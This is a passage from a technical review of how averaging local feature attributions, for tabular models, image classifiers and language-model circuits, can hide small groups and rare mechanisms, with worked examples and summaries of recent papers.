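They also applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to the SHAP values of 10,745 visits by patients with chronic kidney disease. The two main directions corresponded to two kinds of risk factor, one related to creatinine in the blood and the other to protein in the urine. Doctors already know to measure both. The same analysis of the raw data did not show this structure.

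Hierarchical clustering lets the analyst put off choosing the number of clusters until deciding where to stop merging. It can also keep rare effects separate. A few people with very large SHAP values for one blood test are far from everyone else, so under many measures of distance between clusters they merge with the others late. However, a single sample with a misplaced decimal point, such as the one behind feature D, also merges late.

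### The number of clusters and the smallest group

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest choosing $K$ with the silhouette score. The score compares each sample's average distance to its own cluster with its average distance to the nearest other cluster, on a scale from −1 to 1, and averages the results over all samples. On a dataset of iris flowers, the score was 0.65 for two clusters, 0.95 for three and 0.78 for four. The three clusters matched the three species with one exception.

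The choice is rarely this clear. GAM also produced three clusters on data about poisonous and edible mushrooms, but with DeepLIFT attributions, all three shared eight of their top ten features on average.

A small group can easily fail to get its own cluster. Suppose the 9,900 majority samples consist of two equal halves whose explanations differ by a distance $\delta$, and the 100 minority samples are at a distance $D$ from both. With $K = 2$, making each half a cluster leaves the minority in the wrong place, at a total cost of $100D$. Giving the minority its own cluster puts half of the majority in the wrong place, at a cost of $4{,}950\,\delta$. The minority gets a cluster only if

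$$\frac{D}{\delta} > \frac{4{,}950}{100} = 49.5$$

This is half the ratio that a minority feature needed to rank first in the overall average. Setting $K = 3$ would separate all three groups here, but a real majority can usually be divided further, so an added cluster may split the majority again instead of isolating the minority. Choosing $K$ by the average silhouette score does little to prevent this, because the scores of a 1% group can change that average by at most 0.02.

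Clustering each class separately helps, because a small group such as the samples with feature C is a much larger share of its own class than of the whole dataset. An analyst can also increase $K$ beyond the value with the best silhouette score and check whether any small new cluster reappears with different random starting points.

### A few explanations to stand for all

Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *EXPLAINREDUCE*, choose representative explanations without measuring the distance between attribution vectors. They start with local explanations that are themselves simple models, such as the linear models that LIME fits. Each one can make predictions for other samples, so they check how well it reproduces the black box's output there. An explanation covers a sample if its error is at most a tolerance $\varepsilon$. For a chosen set $S$ of explanations $g$, with a loss $\ell$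 that measures the error, the coverage is

$$C(S) = \frac{1}{N}\,\Bigl|\bigl\{\, i : \min_{g \in S} \ell\bigl(g(x_i), f(x_i)\bigr) \le \varepsilon \,\bigr\}\Bigr|$$

The algorithm first picks the explanation that covers the most samples, then repeatedly adds the one that covers the most of those still uncovered. This procedure always reaches at least 63% of the best coverage possible with the same number of explanations, and in experiments it came close to the best. Other versions minimise the average error, or combine it with coverage.

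Seppäläinen and colleagues tested the procedure on twelve datasets. On many of them, about five explanations reproduced the black box on new samples as well as the full set of 500. In one case study, four explanations of a model that classifies particle jets agreed with what physicists expect from theory.

A 1% group adds at most one percentage point to coverage, so the algorithm covers it late. If five explanations cover groups of 60%, 25%, 8%, 4% and 2%, coverage is 99%, but the remaining 1% has no explanation. Minimising the average error helps only if the errors in the small group are very large. Seppäläinen and colleagues say the procedure's main limitation is that it optimises error or coverage over the whole dataset and ignores where in the data the samples lie.

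Unlike clustering, the method identifies the samples it fails to explain. An analyst can list these samples and look for a pattern, or run the method separately for each class.

### Shortcuts in images

Spectral relevance analysis clusters image heat maps produced by layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a network's output back to the pixels. Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) used spectral relevance analysis to find that an image classifier recognised horses partly by a source tag watermarked on the photographs. Hinns and Martens (2025) report in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* that the watermark was present in about 20% of the horse images used for training.

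Hinns and Martens point out that heat-map clustering groups images mainly by where the important pixels are. This is a weakness because a watermark that appears in different corners would probably produce several clusters. Their method, Segment Attribution Tables, instead groups pixels by what they show. A segmentation model outlines named parts of each image, such as "eyes", "mane" or "watermark". The method averages the heat map within each part, ranks the parts by the size of this average, and then averages the ranks over many images.

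The last step again requires deciding how to treat absent features. The segmentation model found teeth in only 26 of 100 chihuahua images. In those 26, teeth had an average rank of 2.65, among the best of the twelve parts. When Hinns and Martens ranked missing parts last in the other 74, the average for teeth over all 100 images worsened to 7.8. An analyst looking for rare shortcuts needs the average over the images that contain the part.

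To test the method, the researchers trained networks to tell horses from zebras and added a watermark in a random corner of some zebra images. They then explained each network's predictions on test images that all had a watermark.

| Zebra training images with a watermark | Average rank of the watermark among 12 parts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9.5 |
| 10% | 9.7 |
| 15% | 5.0 |
| 20% | 3.9 |
| 25% | 2.3 |
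| 50% | 1.9 |

At 15%, the watermark already ranked second, behind the eyes. Checking accuracy would not have revealed the problem so early, because even at 25%, accuracy differed by only 3.6 percentage points between test images with and without watermarks.

At 10%, the watermark ranked about as low as it did for a network trained without watermarks. The method may have missed the shortcut, or the network may not have learned it.

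The experiment shows that the tables can reveal a shortcut that was rare in training. It does not test whether they can find one that is rare among the explained images, since every test image had a watermark. Hinns and Martens also put "watermark" on the list of parts for the segmentation model to find. Someone who did not suspect a watermark might have left it off.

### Searching for groups with a description

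It can be hard to say what the samples in a cluster have in common. Chang, Fishman and Neel (2024), in *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations*, instead search for groups that have a description from the start. They give an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork, in which bright students in the majority tend to study finance and bright students in a minority tend to study mathematics. A model that picks out finance students finds most of the bright students but overlooks those in the minority. In this case, they would look for a group in which the importance of "studies finance" is very different from its overall importance.

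For a feature $j$ and a group $g$ with $|g|$ members, the average feature importance disparity is

$$\left|\frac{1}{|g|}\sum_{i \in g}\phi_{ij} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi_{ij}\right|$$

Both terms are signed means. Chang and colleagues define groups by sensitive attributes such as race, sex, age and marital status. Each attribute gets a weight, and a person belongs to the group if the weighted sum exceeds a threshold.

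Checking every group is impossible. With 16 yes-or-no attributes, there are $3^{16}$, or about 43 million, groups that one can define just by requiring, excluding or ignoring each attribute. The search is feasible because the total attribution of a group is a sum over its members. Among groups of the same size, the one with the highest total also has the highest average, so the search only has to predict who has a high attribution:

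1. Compute the attribution of the chosen feature for every person.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts this attribution from the sensitive attributes.
3. Put a person in the group if the predicted attribution is above a cut-off.
4. Raise the cut-off if the group is too large, lower it if the group is too small, and repeat.
5. Do the same for unusually low attributions, for other group sizes and for other features, and keep the largest disparity.

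Chang and colleagues prove that their algorithm gets close to the largest possible disparity in a manageable number of rounds if it solves the prediction problem perfectly each time. Linear regression only approximates a perfect solution, and the general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

They applied the search to four public datasets with several importance measures. The table lists the largest disparities with SHAP. The last column gives the estimated number of people in the held-out data who belong to the group, based on the size of the dataset and the group's share.

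| Dataset and prediction | Feature | Mean, everyone | Mean, group | Group's share | Held-out members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student: school grades | absences | −0.15 | −2.1 | 2% | 4 |
| COMPAS: reoffending within two years | age | 0.012 | 0.41 | 4% | 49 |
| Bank: opening a deposit account | Euribor interest rate | −0.004 | 0.016 | 3% | 183 |
| Folktables: income above $50,000 | education | 0.023 | 0.15 | 3% | 300 |

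In about half of cases, combining several attributes revealed a larger disparity than any single attribute did. In another group from the COMPAS data, mostly Native American and African American men, the number of earlier offences was much more important to the model's predictions than it was for people in general. Training a separate model for this group, which made up about 9% of the training data, raised accuracy within it by 7% and lowered the false positive rate by 7.5%. This is a good argument for the search, because finding a disparity in attributions led to a better model.

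### When a disparity means less than it seems

Ratios of signed means can exaggerate how important a feature is to a group. Chang and colleagues report that, according to LIME, age is 225 times as important in one Folktables group as in the whole population, but their published means of −0.11 and −0.0007 give a ratio of about 157. Neither ratio means much, because the population's signed mean is close to zero, and dividing by such a small number inflates the ratio for any group.

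A more basic problem is that a disparity can arise even if the model treats everyone identically. In a linear model, age has the same weight for everyone, but a group of young people still has an unusual mean attribution for age because they are young. This seems to have happened in the COMPAS data, where Chang and colleagues compared two types of model and found that the group with the largest disparity for age was defined mainly by being young and not Asian in both. They acknowledge that correlations between a feature and the attributes that define a group can cause part of a disparity.

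Such a wide search can also find disparities that are due to chance. Suppose a feature's attributions have the same distribution in every group, with a standard deviation of 1. The average over 49 people then has a standard error of 0.14. Among 1,000 unrelated groups of that size, the most extreme average would typically be about 3.4 standard errors from the true value, a disparity of almost 0.5 by chance alone.

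Chang and colleagues took three precautions:

- **Minimum size.** Every group had to contain at least 1% of the data, and they searched separately in bands from 1–5% up to 20–25%.
- **Held-out data.** They found the groups in one part of the data and measured the disparities in another, which was 20% of each dataset and half of the small Student dataset. The disparities for LIME, SHAP and gradients were about as large in the new data.
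- **Artificial data.** In a dataset of 4,000 people with no real differences between groups, the largest disparity was 0.13. They then changed how the outcome worked for older Hispanic people, about 13% of the total. The search found disparities of 27.1, 10.6 and 1.8 for the three features involved and at most 0.03 for the others. The group found for the top feature contained 64% of the people affected.

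These are sensible safeguards, and the artificial data make it unlikely that the search would report large disparities where none exist. But a minimum group size of 1% offers little protection in a small dataset. The Student result comes from about four held-out students, so one or two with unusual records could account for it. The minimum also rules out groups as small as the samples with feature C. Held-out data lose some of their value if the analyst measures many groups on them and reports the largest disparity, because that disparity may be large partly by chance. Confirming it on a third set of data would avoid this problem.

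### Averaging effect curves

To find out whether a model uses a feature differently in different groups, one can vary the feature and watch the score. For each sample, change feature $j$ to a series of values $v$, keep everything else fixed and plot the model's output. This is an individual conditional expectation curve. The average of these curves is the partial dependence plot:

$$\text{PD}_j(v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(v, x_{i,-j})$$

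where $x_{i,-j}$ stands for the other features of sample $i$. This is the simplest case of what an average can lose. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, give an example in which the outcome, apart from noise, is

$$y = \begin{cases} \phantom{-}3x_1 + x_3 & \text{if } x_3 > 0 \\ -3x_1 + x_3 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

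and all features are uniform between −1 and 1. Half the curves for $x_1$ rise with a slope of 3 and half fall with a slope of −3. Their average is flat, so $x_1$ seems to have no effect, although it strongly affects every sample. A real example in the same paper is bicycle rentals. The effect of the hour of the day is different on working days and days off, and the average curve describes neither well.

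If the groups are unequal in size, the average looks more convincing but is still wrong for the smaller one. With 1% of samples in the rising group, the average slope is $0.01 \times 3 - 0.99 \times 3 = -2.94$. This is close to the majority's slope of $-3$ and gives no sign that the effect is reversed for the other 1%.

### Splitting the data until the curves agree

Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, look for regions of the data in which the individual curves have the same shape. The method first subtracts each curve's own average, so that only its shape counts. It then tries every possible split on every other feature, such as $x_3 \le 0$ against $x_3 > 0$. For each split, it adds up the squared distances between the curves and the average curve of their region:

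$$R = \sum_{\text{regions}}\ \sum_{i \in \text{region}}\ \sum_{v} \bigl(\text{curve}_i(v) - \text{average curve}(v)\bigr)^2$$

The method chooses the split with the smallest total and repeats the process within each region. Because the curves are centred, a group with unusual feature values stands out only if the model responds differently there. This avoids the problem with the age disparities.

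In one simulation, the effect of $x_2$ depends on two other features:

| Region | Slope of $x_2$ |
|---|---|
| $x_3 = 0$, $x_1 > 0$ | 16 |
| $x_3 = 0$, $x_1 \le 0$ | 8 |
| $x_3 = 1$, $x_1 > 0$ | 0 |
| $x_3 = 1$, $x_1 \le 0$ | −8 |

The regions are about the same size, so the average slope is 4, which doesn't match the slope in any of them. Applied to a random forest trained on 500 samples, REPID split first on $x_3$, which removed 83.5% of the variation between curves, and then on $x_1$ in both halves. Together the splits removed 97.5% of the variation.

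REPID examined how age affects the predicted chance of survival for 891 Titanic passengers. The average curve falls until about age 20 and is then flat, but the regions differ greatly. For men in the middle and lower classes, the chance drops steeply between childhood and ages 20 to 30, while women with expensive tickets have a high chance at any age. The splits removed 64% of the variation, leaving the rest within the regions.

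An earlier method called VINE clusters the curves first and then looks for a rule that describes each cluster. Herbinger and colleagues show that its result depends on the number of clusters. In the simulation, two clusters gave a sensible division, but starting with five produced clusters that mixed curves of different shapes. The rules for different clusters can also overlap, whereas REPID's regions never do because each split divides the samples into two separate parts.

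REPID finds different regions for each feature, which is inconvenient when a model has many features. The 2023 paper generalises it to GADGET, which adds up the variation over several features and looks for one set of regions that reduces the total. In the example with the flat average curve, a single split near $x_3 = 0$ removed almost all the variation. GADGET also works with SHAP values, where it looks for regions in which samples with the same value of a feature have similar attributions. Herbinger and colleagues prove that enough splits will remove all the variation if the method may split on every feature involved in an interaction. That could take too many regions to interpret, so they recommend a shallow tree when simplicity matters more.

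Small groups are more likely to be split off here than in clustering with medoids, because the distances are squared. Splitting off a group with share $\pi$ whose slope differs from the rest by $\Delta$ removes variation in proportion to $\pi(1-\pi)\Delta^2$. A 1% group is split off before two halves of the majority whose slopes differ by $\delta$ only if $\Delta$ is at least about five times $\delta$, compared with almost 50 times for medoids.

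Later splits can still find the 1% group, but the stopping rules may prevent them. REPID required at least 10 samples per region in simulations and 30 for the Titanic data. It also stopped when a split achieved less than 15% or 20% of the previous split's improvement. If the 1% group differs from the majority only as much as the two halves differ from each other, splitting it off achieves about 4% of the first split's improvement, so the method stops before separating the group. A lower threshold would allow that split, but also more splits that reflect noise.

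Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that slightly different data can make a decision tree split differently. Their estimates of how strongly features interact were consistent over 30 repetitions of each simulation, but an analyst who wants to act on a particular region should check that it reappears in resampled data. The curves may also be unreliable where features are correlated, because varying one feature alone can create combinations that never occur. GADGET can instead use accumulated local effects, which change a feature only slightly around its real values.

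## Averaging attributions over prompts in language models

Researchers also compute attributions for the parts inside a model instead of its inputs. In language models, they often do this to find a circuit, a set of components that carries out a particular task. They score every component on many prompts, average the scores and keep the components with the largest averages. They usually add up a component's scores over the words of each prompt before averaging over prompts, and either step can hide a component.

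### Attribution patching

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Its main components are attention heads, which move information between token positions, and layers of neurons that process each position separately. An edge is a connection from the output of one component to the input of another.

A standard test task is indirect object identification (IOI). After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". To test an edge by activation patching, researchers run the model on this prompt and on an altered prompt with different names. They then run the original prompt again, replacing the signal on that edge with the one from the altered prompt. The edge matters if the replacement changes a chosen metric $M$, such as how much more likely the model is to predict "Mary" than "John".

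Activation patching needs a separate run for every edge on every prompt. According to Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, GPT-2 small, an early language model, has 32,491 edges, so testing them all on 500 prompts would take more than 16 million runs. Attribution patching estimates the same effects from a gradient. For an edge $e$ from component $u$ to component $v$, the estimate is

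$$g(e) = (z_u^* - z_u)^\top \nabla_v M$$

Here $z_u$ is the output of $u$ on the original prompt, $z_u^*$ is its output on the altered prompt, and $\nabla_v M$ is the gradient of the metric with respect to the input to $v$. If the output of $u$ is a single number that goes from 3 to 1, and the gradient is 0.4, then $g(e) = -0.8$. The method resembles gradient times input, and it takes two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt, however many edges there are.

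The estimate can be poor. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports that estimates correlate weakly with the effects of real patching ($R^2 = 0.27$) and are about twice as large. Many later studies use integrated gradients instead, with the altered prompt as the baseline. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that a single gradient close to zero gives a component a low score even if its activity matters a lot.

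### From scores to a circuit

Let $g_{it}(e)$ be the score of edge $e$ on prompt $i$ at token position $t$. The usual overall score is

$$\bar g(e) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t} g_{it}(e)$$

Researchers then keep the edges with the largest $|\bar g(e)|$. Because they take the absolute value last, after averaging, positive and negative effects can cancel across positions and across prompts. An edge that matters on only a few prompts also gets a low score, as a feature with low prevalence does.

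To check a circuit, they replace the signals on all other edges with those from the altered prompt and measure its faithfulness:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

where $m$ is the metric with only the named part left intact. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour on the metric. Values can be above 1 or below 0.

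### Cancellation and dilution across token positions

Here are three invented edges on a prompt with ten tokens:

| Edge | Scores | Sum | Sum of sizes | Largest size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | +5 and −5 at two positions, 0 elsewhere | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Q | +5 at one position, 0 elsewhere | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| R | +0.8 at every position | 8 | 8 | 0.8 |

The sum ranks R first and P last, although R has only a small effect at any position. Summing absolute values instead moves P out of last place but still ranks R above Q.

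Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured both problems for IOI in GPT-2 small. To measure cancellation, they ranked the edges by the sum of sizes and by the size of each prompt's sum. The top 1% of the two rankings differed by 17.1%, compared with 3.9% when they used the same rule on different subsets of the data. To measure dilution, they compared the sum of sizes with the largest size at any position, and the top 1% differed by 17.5%, compared with 3.6% for the same rule on different subsets. The top 1% of the 32,491 edges is about 325 edges, so a difference of about 17% affects about 56 of them.

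We can tell from these numbers that the aggregation rule matters, but not which rule is best. They also don't measure cancellation between prompts, because every rule compared takes absolute values before summing over prompts.

Attribution can be concentrated in very few positions. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that in five models, 64–74% of the total attribution on prompts with repeated sequences was at the position where the model makes its prediction.

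### A separate score for each position

Haklay and colleagues' remedy, position-aware edge attribution patching, scores each edge separately at every position, so a circuit can include an edge at one position and leave it out at others. The method also scores edges between positions, which exist only inside attention heads. A head's queries and keys determine which positions it reads from, and its values determine what it reads. To score edges between positions, the method replaces one query, key or value with its version from the altered prompt, recomputes the head's output, and multiplies the change by the gradient.

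Averaging position by position works only if each position has the same role in every prompt. For other data, the researchers divide prompts into labelled spans. In a sentence about how long an event lasted, "war" and "Black Plague" would both be the subject, although they differ in length. For an edge between two spans, the score is

$$g_{\text{span}}(e) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \sum_{e' \in E_i(e)} g_i(e')$$

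where $E_i(e)$ contains the token-level edges of prompt $i$ that connect the two spans. Opposite effects can still cancel within a span or between prompts, but no longer between different spans.

They tested the method on three tasks with GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, using 500 prompts to find each circuit and 500 to evaluate it. Position-aware circuits reached high faithfulness at much smaller sizes than conventional circuits. On one task, in which the model completes a year that must be later than a given one, the position-aware circuits needed orders of magnitude fewer edges. Part of this difference arises because a conventional circuit must include an edge at every position or at none.

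The choice of spans also affects how faithful the circuits are. A language model that designed the spans from the text alone put all four digits of the starting year into one span. When its input also showed which tokens had large gradients, it separated the first two digits from the last two, as the human-designed version did, and the resulting circuits were more faithful at small sizes. The main restriction is that every prompt must contain the same spans in the same order.

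Summing attributions over positions later can also help. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces features in an image-generating model, does this only after building the graph of connections. Otherwise, a source whose effects cancel across positions would be left out of the graph.

### How much circuits vary between prompts

A circuit can be faithful on average and still describe the model badly on many prompts. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) finds this for a well-known indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in GPT-2. Faithfulness varied by up to 50 percentage points across the middle half of the prompts. Scores were consistently higher when the correct name came second, as Mary does in "When John and Mary…", than when it came first.

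Some of the variation comes from the measure itself. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found prompts on which a circuit's error was about 20 times the full model's effect, even when they had built the circuit for that prompt alone. The full model's effect on such prompts was usually close to zero. If the model changes a probability difference by 0.01 and the circuit changes it by 0.21, the error is 20 times the effect but only 0.20 in absolute terms. This convincingly explains the extreme scores, but it is less clear that it explains the wide spread among ordinary prompts.

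It also doesn't explain why different prompts have different circuits. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that test whether GPT-2 small chooses a singular or plural verb. The sentence templates formed two groups. Circuits within a group shared many edges but had almost none in common with circuits from the other group, so an average over all the templates would mix the two groups.

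A model can even use the same component differently on two groups of prompts. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced one IOI circuit per prompt and clustered the results. GPT-2's circuits split cleanly by the order of the two names, while those of Pythia-160M, another small model, split into more groups by wording. One attention head that copies the answer to the output appeared in both GPT-2 groups but received very different inputs. When the answer came second, the head relied on a signal that marked the second item in a pair. An average score for this head would show that it matters in both groups, but not that it finds the name in two ways. Franco and colleagues instead represent each cluster by its most typical circuit, much as GAM uses medoids.

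Other evidence points to more overlap. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) examines the graphs of 100 prompts for each of several concepts, such as toxicity and sentiment. The graphs differ in their outer parts but share a core of features. An average should capture such a core but is likely to lose the less common parts.

### Mixing tasks in one average

Rai and colleagues tested the effect of averaging attributions over prompts that need different mechanisms. They found circuits for IOI, for completing a repeated sequence, and for an equal mixture of the two, each time keeping the top 5% of GPT-2's edges.

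| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on IOI | Faithfulness on sequences |
|---|---|---|
| IOI only | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Sequences only | −0.47 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The mixed circuit works on both tasks, so we can't tell from its faithfulness that it combines two mechanisms. Of its edges, 39% appeared only in the IOI circuit, 32% only in the sequence circuit, 27% in both and 2% in neither.

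They then varied the mixture in steps of 10%. With 30% IOI prompts, the circuit was 88% as faithful on IOI as a dedicated circuit, and with 40% it matched the dedicated circuit. In Llama-3.1-8B, faithfulness on both tasks stayed close to that of the dedicated circuits in every mixture, even when one task made up only 10% of the prompts. So averaging can preserve a moderately rare mechanism, probably because a circuit with 5% of all edges can include many edges with low averages. Rai and colleagues did not test a 1% group, and warn that an average may only partly recover mechanisms that few prompts use.

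Even with equal numbers of prompts from each task, the averaged circuit can fail on one of them. In one Llama test with a single-gradient estimate, a half-and-half circuit had a faithfulness of 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on recalling which object was in which box, compared with 0.49 for the second task's dedicated circuit. The mixed circuit contained about 73% of the dedicated circuit's edges, so missing the remaining quarter was enough to make it fail on that task.

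Prompts for the same task can also need different circuits. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of task variants, such as prompts with two or three names. They counted a circuit as transferring to the other variant unless its faithfulness fell short by more than sampling noise could explain. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 pairs, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. For example, when Qwen2.5-7B had to recall one of eight objects, the circuit for the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth.

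### Grouping prompts before averaging

Rai and colleagues therefore cluster the prompts first. For each prompt, they record which edges make up 99% of its total attribution. They compress these records to 20 numbers per prompt, cluster similar prompts with k-means, and average the attribution scores within each cluster. On GPT-2 prompts from two tasks, this gave seven clusters, each containing prompts from only one task.

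The harder test was on the seven pairs of variants whose circuits didn't transfer in either direction. Clustering put 87–100% of the prompts into clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. In four pairs, the clusters' circuits clearly worked on different variants, and in a fifth the pattern was weaker. Random groups produced a similar split in two pairs. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. The method is useful when mechanisms differ sharply, but a cluster alone is weak evidence of a separate mechanism. The researchers also set the number of clusters to the known number of variants, which an analyst with unlabelled prompts couldn't do.

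*Circuit-Diff* (2026) uses two summaries instead of groups. It scores each feature on several phrasings of the same fact, then combines the scores using the earlier power formula with exponents of 1/2 and 2. A feature that scores 1 on each of four phrasings has the same ordinary mean as one that scores 4 on one phrasing and 0 on the rest. An exponent of 1/2 gives them 1 and 0.25, which favours the feature that recurs, while an exponent of 2 gives them 1 and 2. But *Circuit-Diff* first discards any feature that moves in opposite directions on different phrasings, so it would miss features whose scores cancel in a signed mean.

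### Global weights between learned features

Attention heads and neurons often have several unrelated functions. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, instead uses learned features, which are active on few tokens and often correspond to a recognisable concept. The researchers train a second network to reproduce the outputs of a language model's neuron layers using these features. They can then draw an attribution graph for a single prompt, showing how much each active feature contributes to the others.

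*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) had already split the contribution of one such feature to another into two factors: the activation of the source feature, $a_i$, which depends on the prompt, and a fixed weight, $V_{ij}$, which Ameisen and colleagues call the virtual weight. Virtual weights need no averaging over prompts, but they are not a reliable global explanation alone. Millions of features share the same channels, so two features that are never active together can have a large virtual weight that never affects the output. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference.

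To filter it out, they average over a dataset. The expected residual attribution (ERA) is the average contribution of source $i$ to target $j$, counting only tokens where the target is active:

$$V_{ij}^{\text{ERA}} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbf{1}(a_j > 0)\,a_i\bigr]\,V_{ij}$$

The target-weighted version (TWERA) weights each token by how active the target is:

$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

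The reason they give for the weighting is that weak activations often have unrelated meanings. The division also changes how the score treats rare features. Suppose the virtual weight is 0.3, the source has an activation of 2 whenever it is active, and the target has an activation of 5:

| Target active on | Source active on | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of tokens | all of those | 0.06 | 0.6 |
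| 0.01% of tokens | all of those | 0.00006 | 0.6 |
| 0.01% of tokens | 1% of those | 0.0000006 | 0.006 |

ERA is a thousand times smaller for the rare target, while TWERA is the same for both. TWERA still gives a low score to a source that is rarely active alongside its target, so it can hide an unusual cause of a common feature. It also has the same weakness as averaging over a word's occurrences. If a target is active on only one token in the dataset, any feature active there can get a high score.

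Ameisen and colleagues examine a feature that makes the model name a game. They show that sorting its connections by TWERA removes many unrelated concepts from the top of the list, while a connection to Ultimate frisbee stays near the top. But they also report that many extremely small virtual weights have high TWERA values, so the method does more than remove interference. TWERA depends heavily on which features are active together, so the result depends on the dataset, as *Circuit Insights* (2025) points out.

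TWERA also handles inhibition badly. If one feature always prevents another from becoming active, the two are never active together, so the score is zero however strong the inhibition is. Both formulas leave out effects that pass through attention heads. Ameisen and colleagues found most global connections hard to understand, partly for this reason.

*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tests several methods, including TWERA, on a small artificial model with interference weights. One method learns which weights to keep, and it separated useful weights from interference most cleanly, while the others did poorly.

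Restricting the analysis to one kind of prompt also reduces interference. Ameisen and colleagues used 10,000 addition problems, covering every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, and kept only features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the virtual weights between these features then made sense without averaging. For example, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 were connected to features for answers ending in 5. However, the cut-off would remove a feature that the model uses for only a few sums.

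## What a low global score proves and how many samples a mean needs

A low score in a global explanation doesn't prove that a feature can be dropped, though people often infer this. Feature C in the invented dataset has a low mean only because few samples have the feature. A feature can also score zero even though it changes most predictions. Any mean over a sample of the data has a random error, which is largest for the smallest groups.

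### A score of zero for a feature the model uses

In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg show that a feature can affect a model's output even if its mean absolute interventional SHAP value is exactly zero. Their example is a function of two features whose data lie on a ring. The first feature's SHAP value is zero everywhere on the ring, yet the output clearly changes with that feature.

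In a smaller, invented example, a shop sells small red, small blue and large green products in equal numbers. The table shows a model's score for every combination of size and color, with brackets around the scores for combinations that never occur.

| | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Red | +1 | (−5) |
| Blue | −1 | (+5) |
| Green | (0) | 0 |

The average score is 0. If SHAP reveals a small red product's colour first, it combines red with the sizes in the data, which are two thirds small and one third large. The expected score becomes $\tfrac{2}{3}(1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-5) = -1$, so colour contributes −1. If SHAP reveals the size first, the expected score stays at 0 and colour then raises it to +1, so colour contributes +1. The two contributions average to zero. For small blue products, the contributions have the opposite signs and also average to zero. Colour contributes nothing for large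 green products in either order.

So colour has a mean absolute SHAP value of zero, even though changing a small product from red to blue changes its score by 2. SHAP attributes this whole change to size, which stays the same.

The scores of −5 and +5 cause the problem. They affect no real prediction, but interventional SHAP mixes features from different rows, so it runs the model on large red products. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found their ring function with a linear program, which is possible because SHAP values are linear in the model's outputs. The program forces the SHAP values to be zero on the data and maximizes the difference between the outputs at two points that differ only in the first feature. The function does not come from a trained model, so the example proves that the inference is invalid but does not show how often it fails in practice.

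### Shuffling the columns first

Their solution is to include the missing combinations. In the extended distribution, each feature takes the same values as in the data, but independently of the other features. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a function ignores a feature everywhere on this extended data if and only if the feature's SHAP value is zero at every point in it. In the colour example, the SHAP value of colour is −3 for large red products and +3 for large blue ones. Each group makes up a ninth of the extended data, so the mean absolute SHAP value is 0.67 instead of zero.

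A second theorem covers scores that are small but not zero. Suppose the model's output $f$ is between 0 and 1, and a feature's mean absolute SHAP value, computed and averaged over the extended distribution $\mu^*$, is at most $\varepsilon$. Then there is a function $g$ that ignores the feature and satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu^*}\bigl[(f(x) - g(x))^2\bigr] < d^2 \varepsilon$$

In practice, the analyst shuffles each column of the data independently, then computes SHAP values on the shuffled rows and averages them. A third theorem gives nearly the same bound for KernelSHAP, the most popular approximation, with an extra term for its own sampling error.

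The bound is weak for models with many features. Always predicting 0.5 has a squared error of at most 0.25, so the theorem is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below $0.25/d^2$. This threshold is 0.000625 for 20 features and impractically small for the hundreds of thousands of strings in Drebin.

The theorem also doesn't help with feature C, because shuffling a column doesn't change how many samples have the feature. A function that ignores C has a small average error, but all of it falls on the few samples with C. In general, if all the error falls on a share $\pi$ of the shuffled rows, the bound allows an average error of up to $d^2\varepsilon/\pi$ on those rows.

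Shuffling can make a small group harder to detect. If three strings always occur together in 0.1% of apps, the shuffled data contain all three in only about one row in a billion. If the model's output changes only when all three are present, each string's score would be far smaller than on the real data.

Since the theorem holds for any distribution, an analyst can apply it to one class by shuffling and explaining only that class's rows. Feature C is in 10% of the minority's rows, so it is easier to notice there. Feature B is in all of them, so it never varies and gets a score of zero. A low score in this test means that a feature hardly affects differences within the class, but the model may still need that feature to recognise the class.

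Bhattacharjee and colleagues do not recommend SHAP as a first choice for removing features. They list ten recent scientific papers that use mean absolute SHAP values, mostly to select features for closer study. One, on wastewater treatment, looks at the top 4 of 32 features. A more direct check before deleting a feature is to retrain the model without it and compare the share of samples the two models recognise in each class and family.

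### The standard error of a class mean

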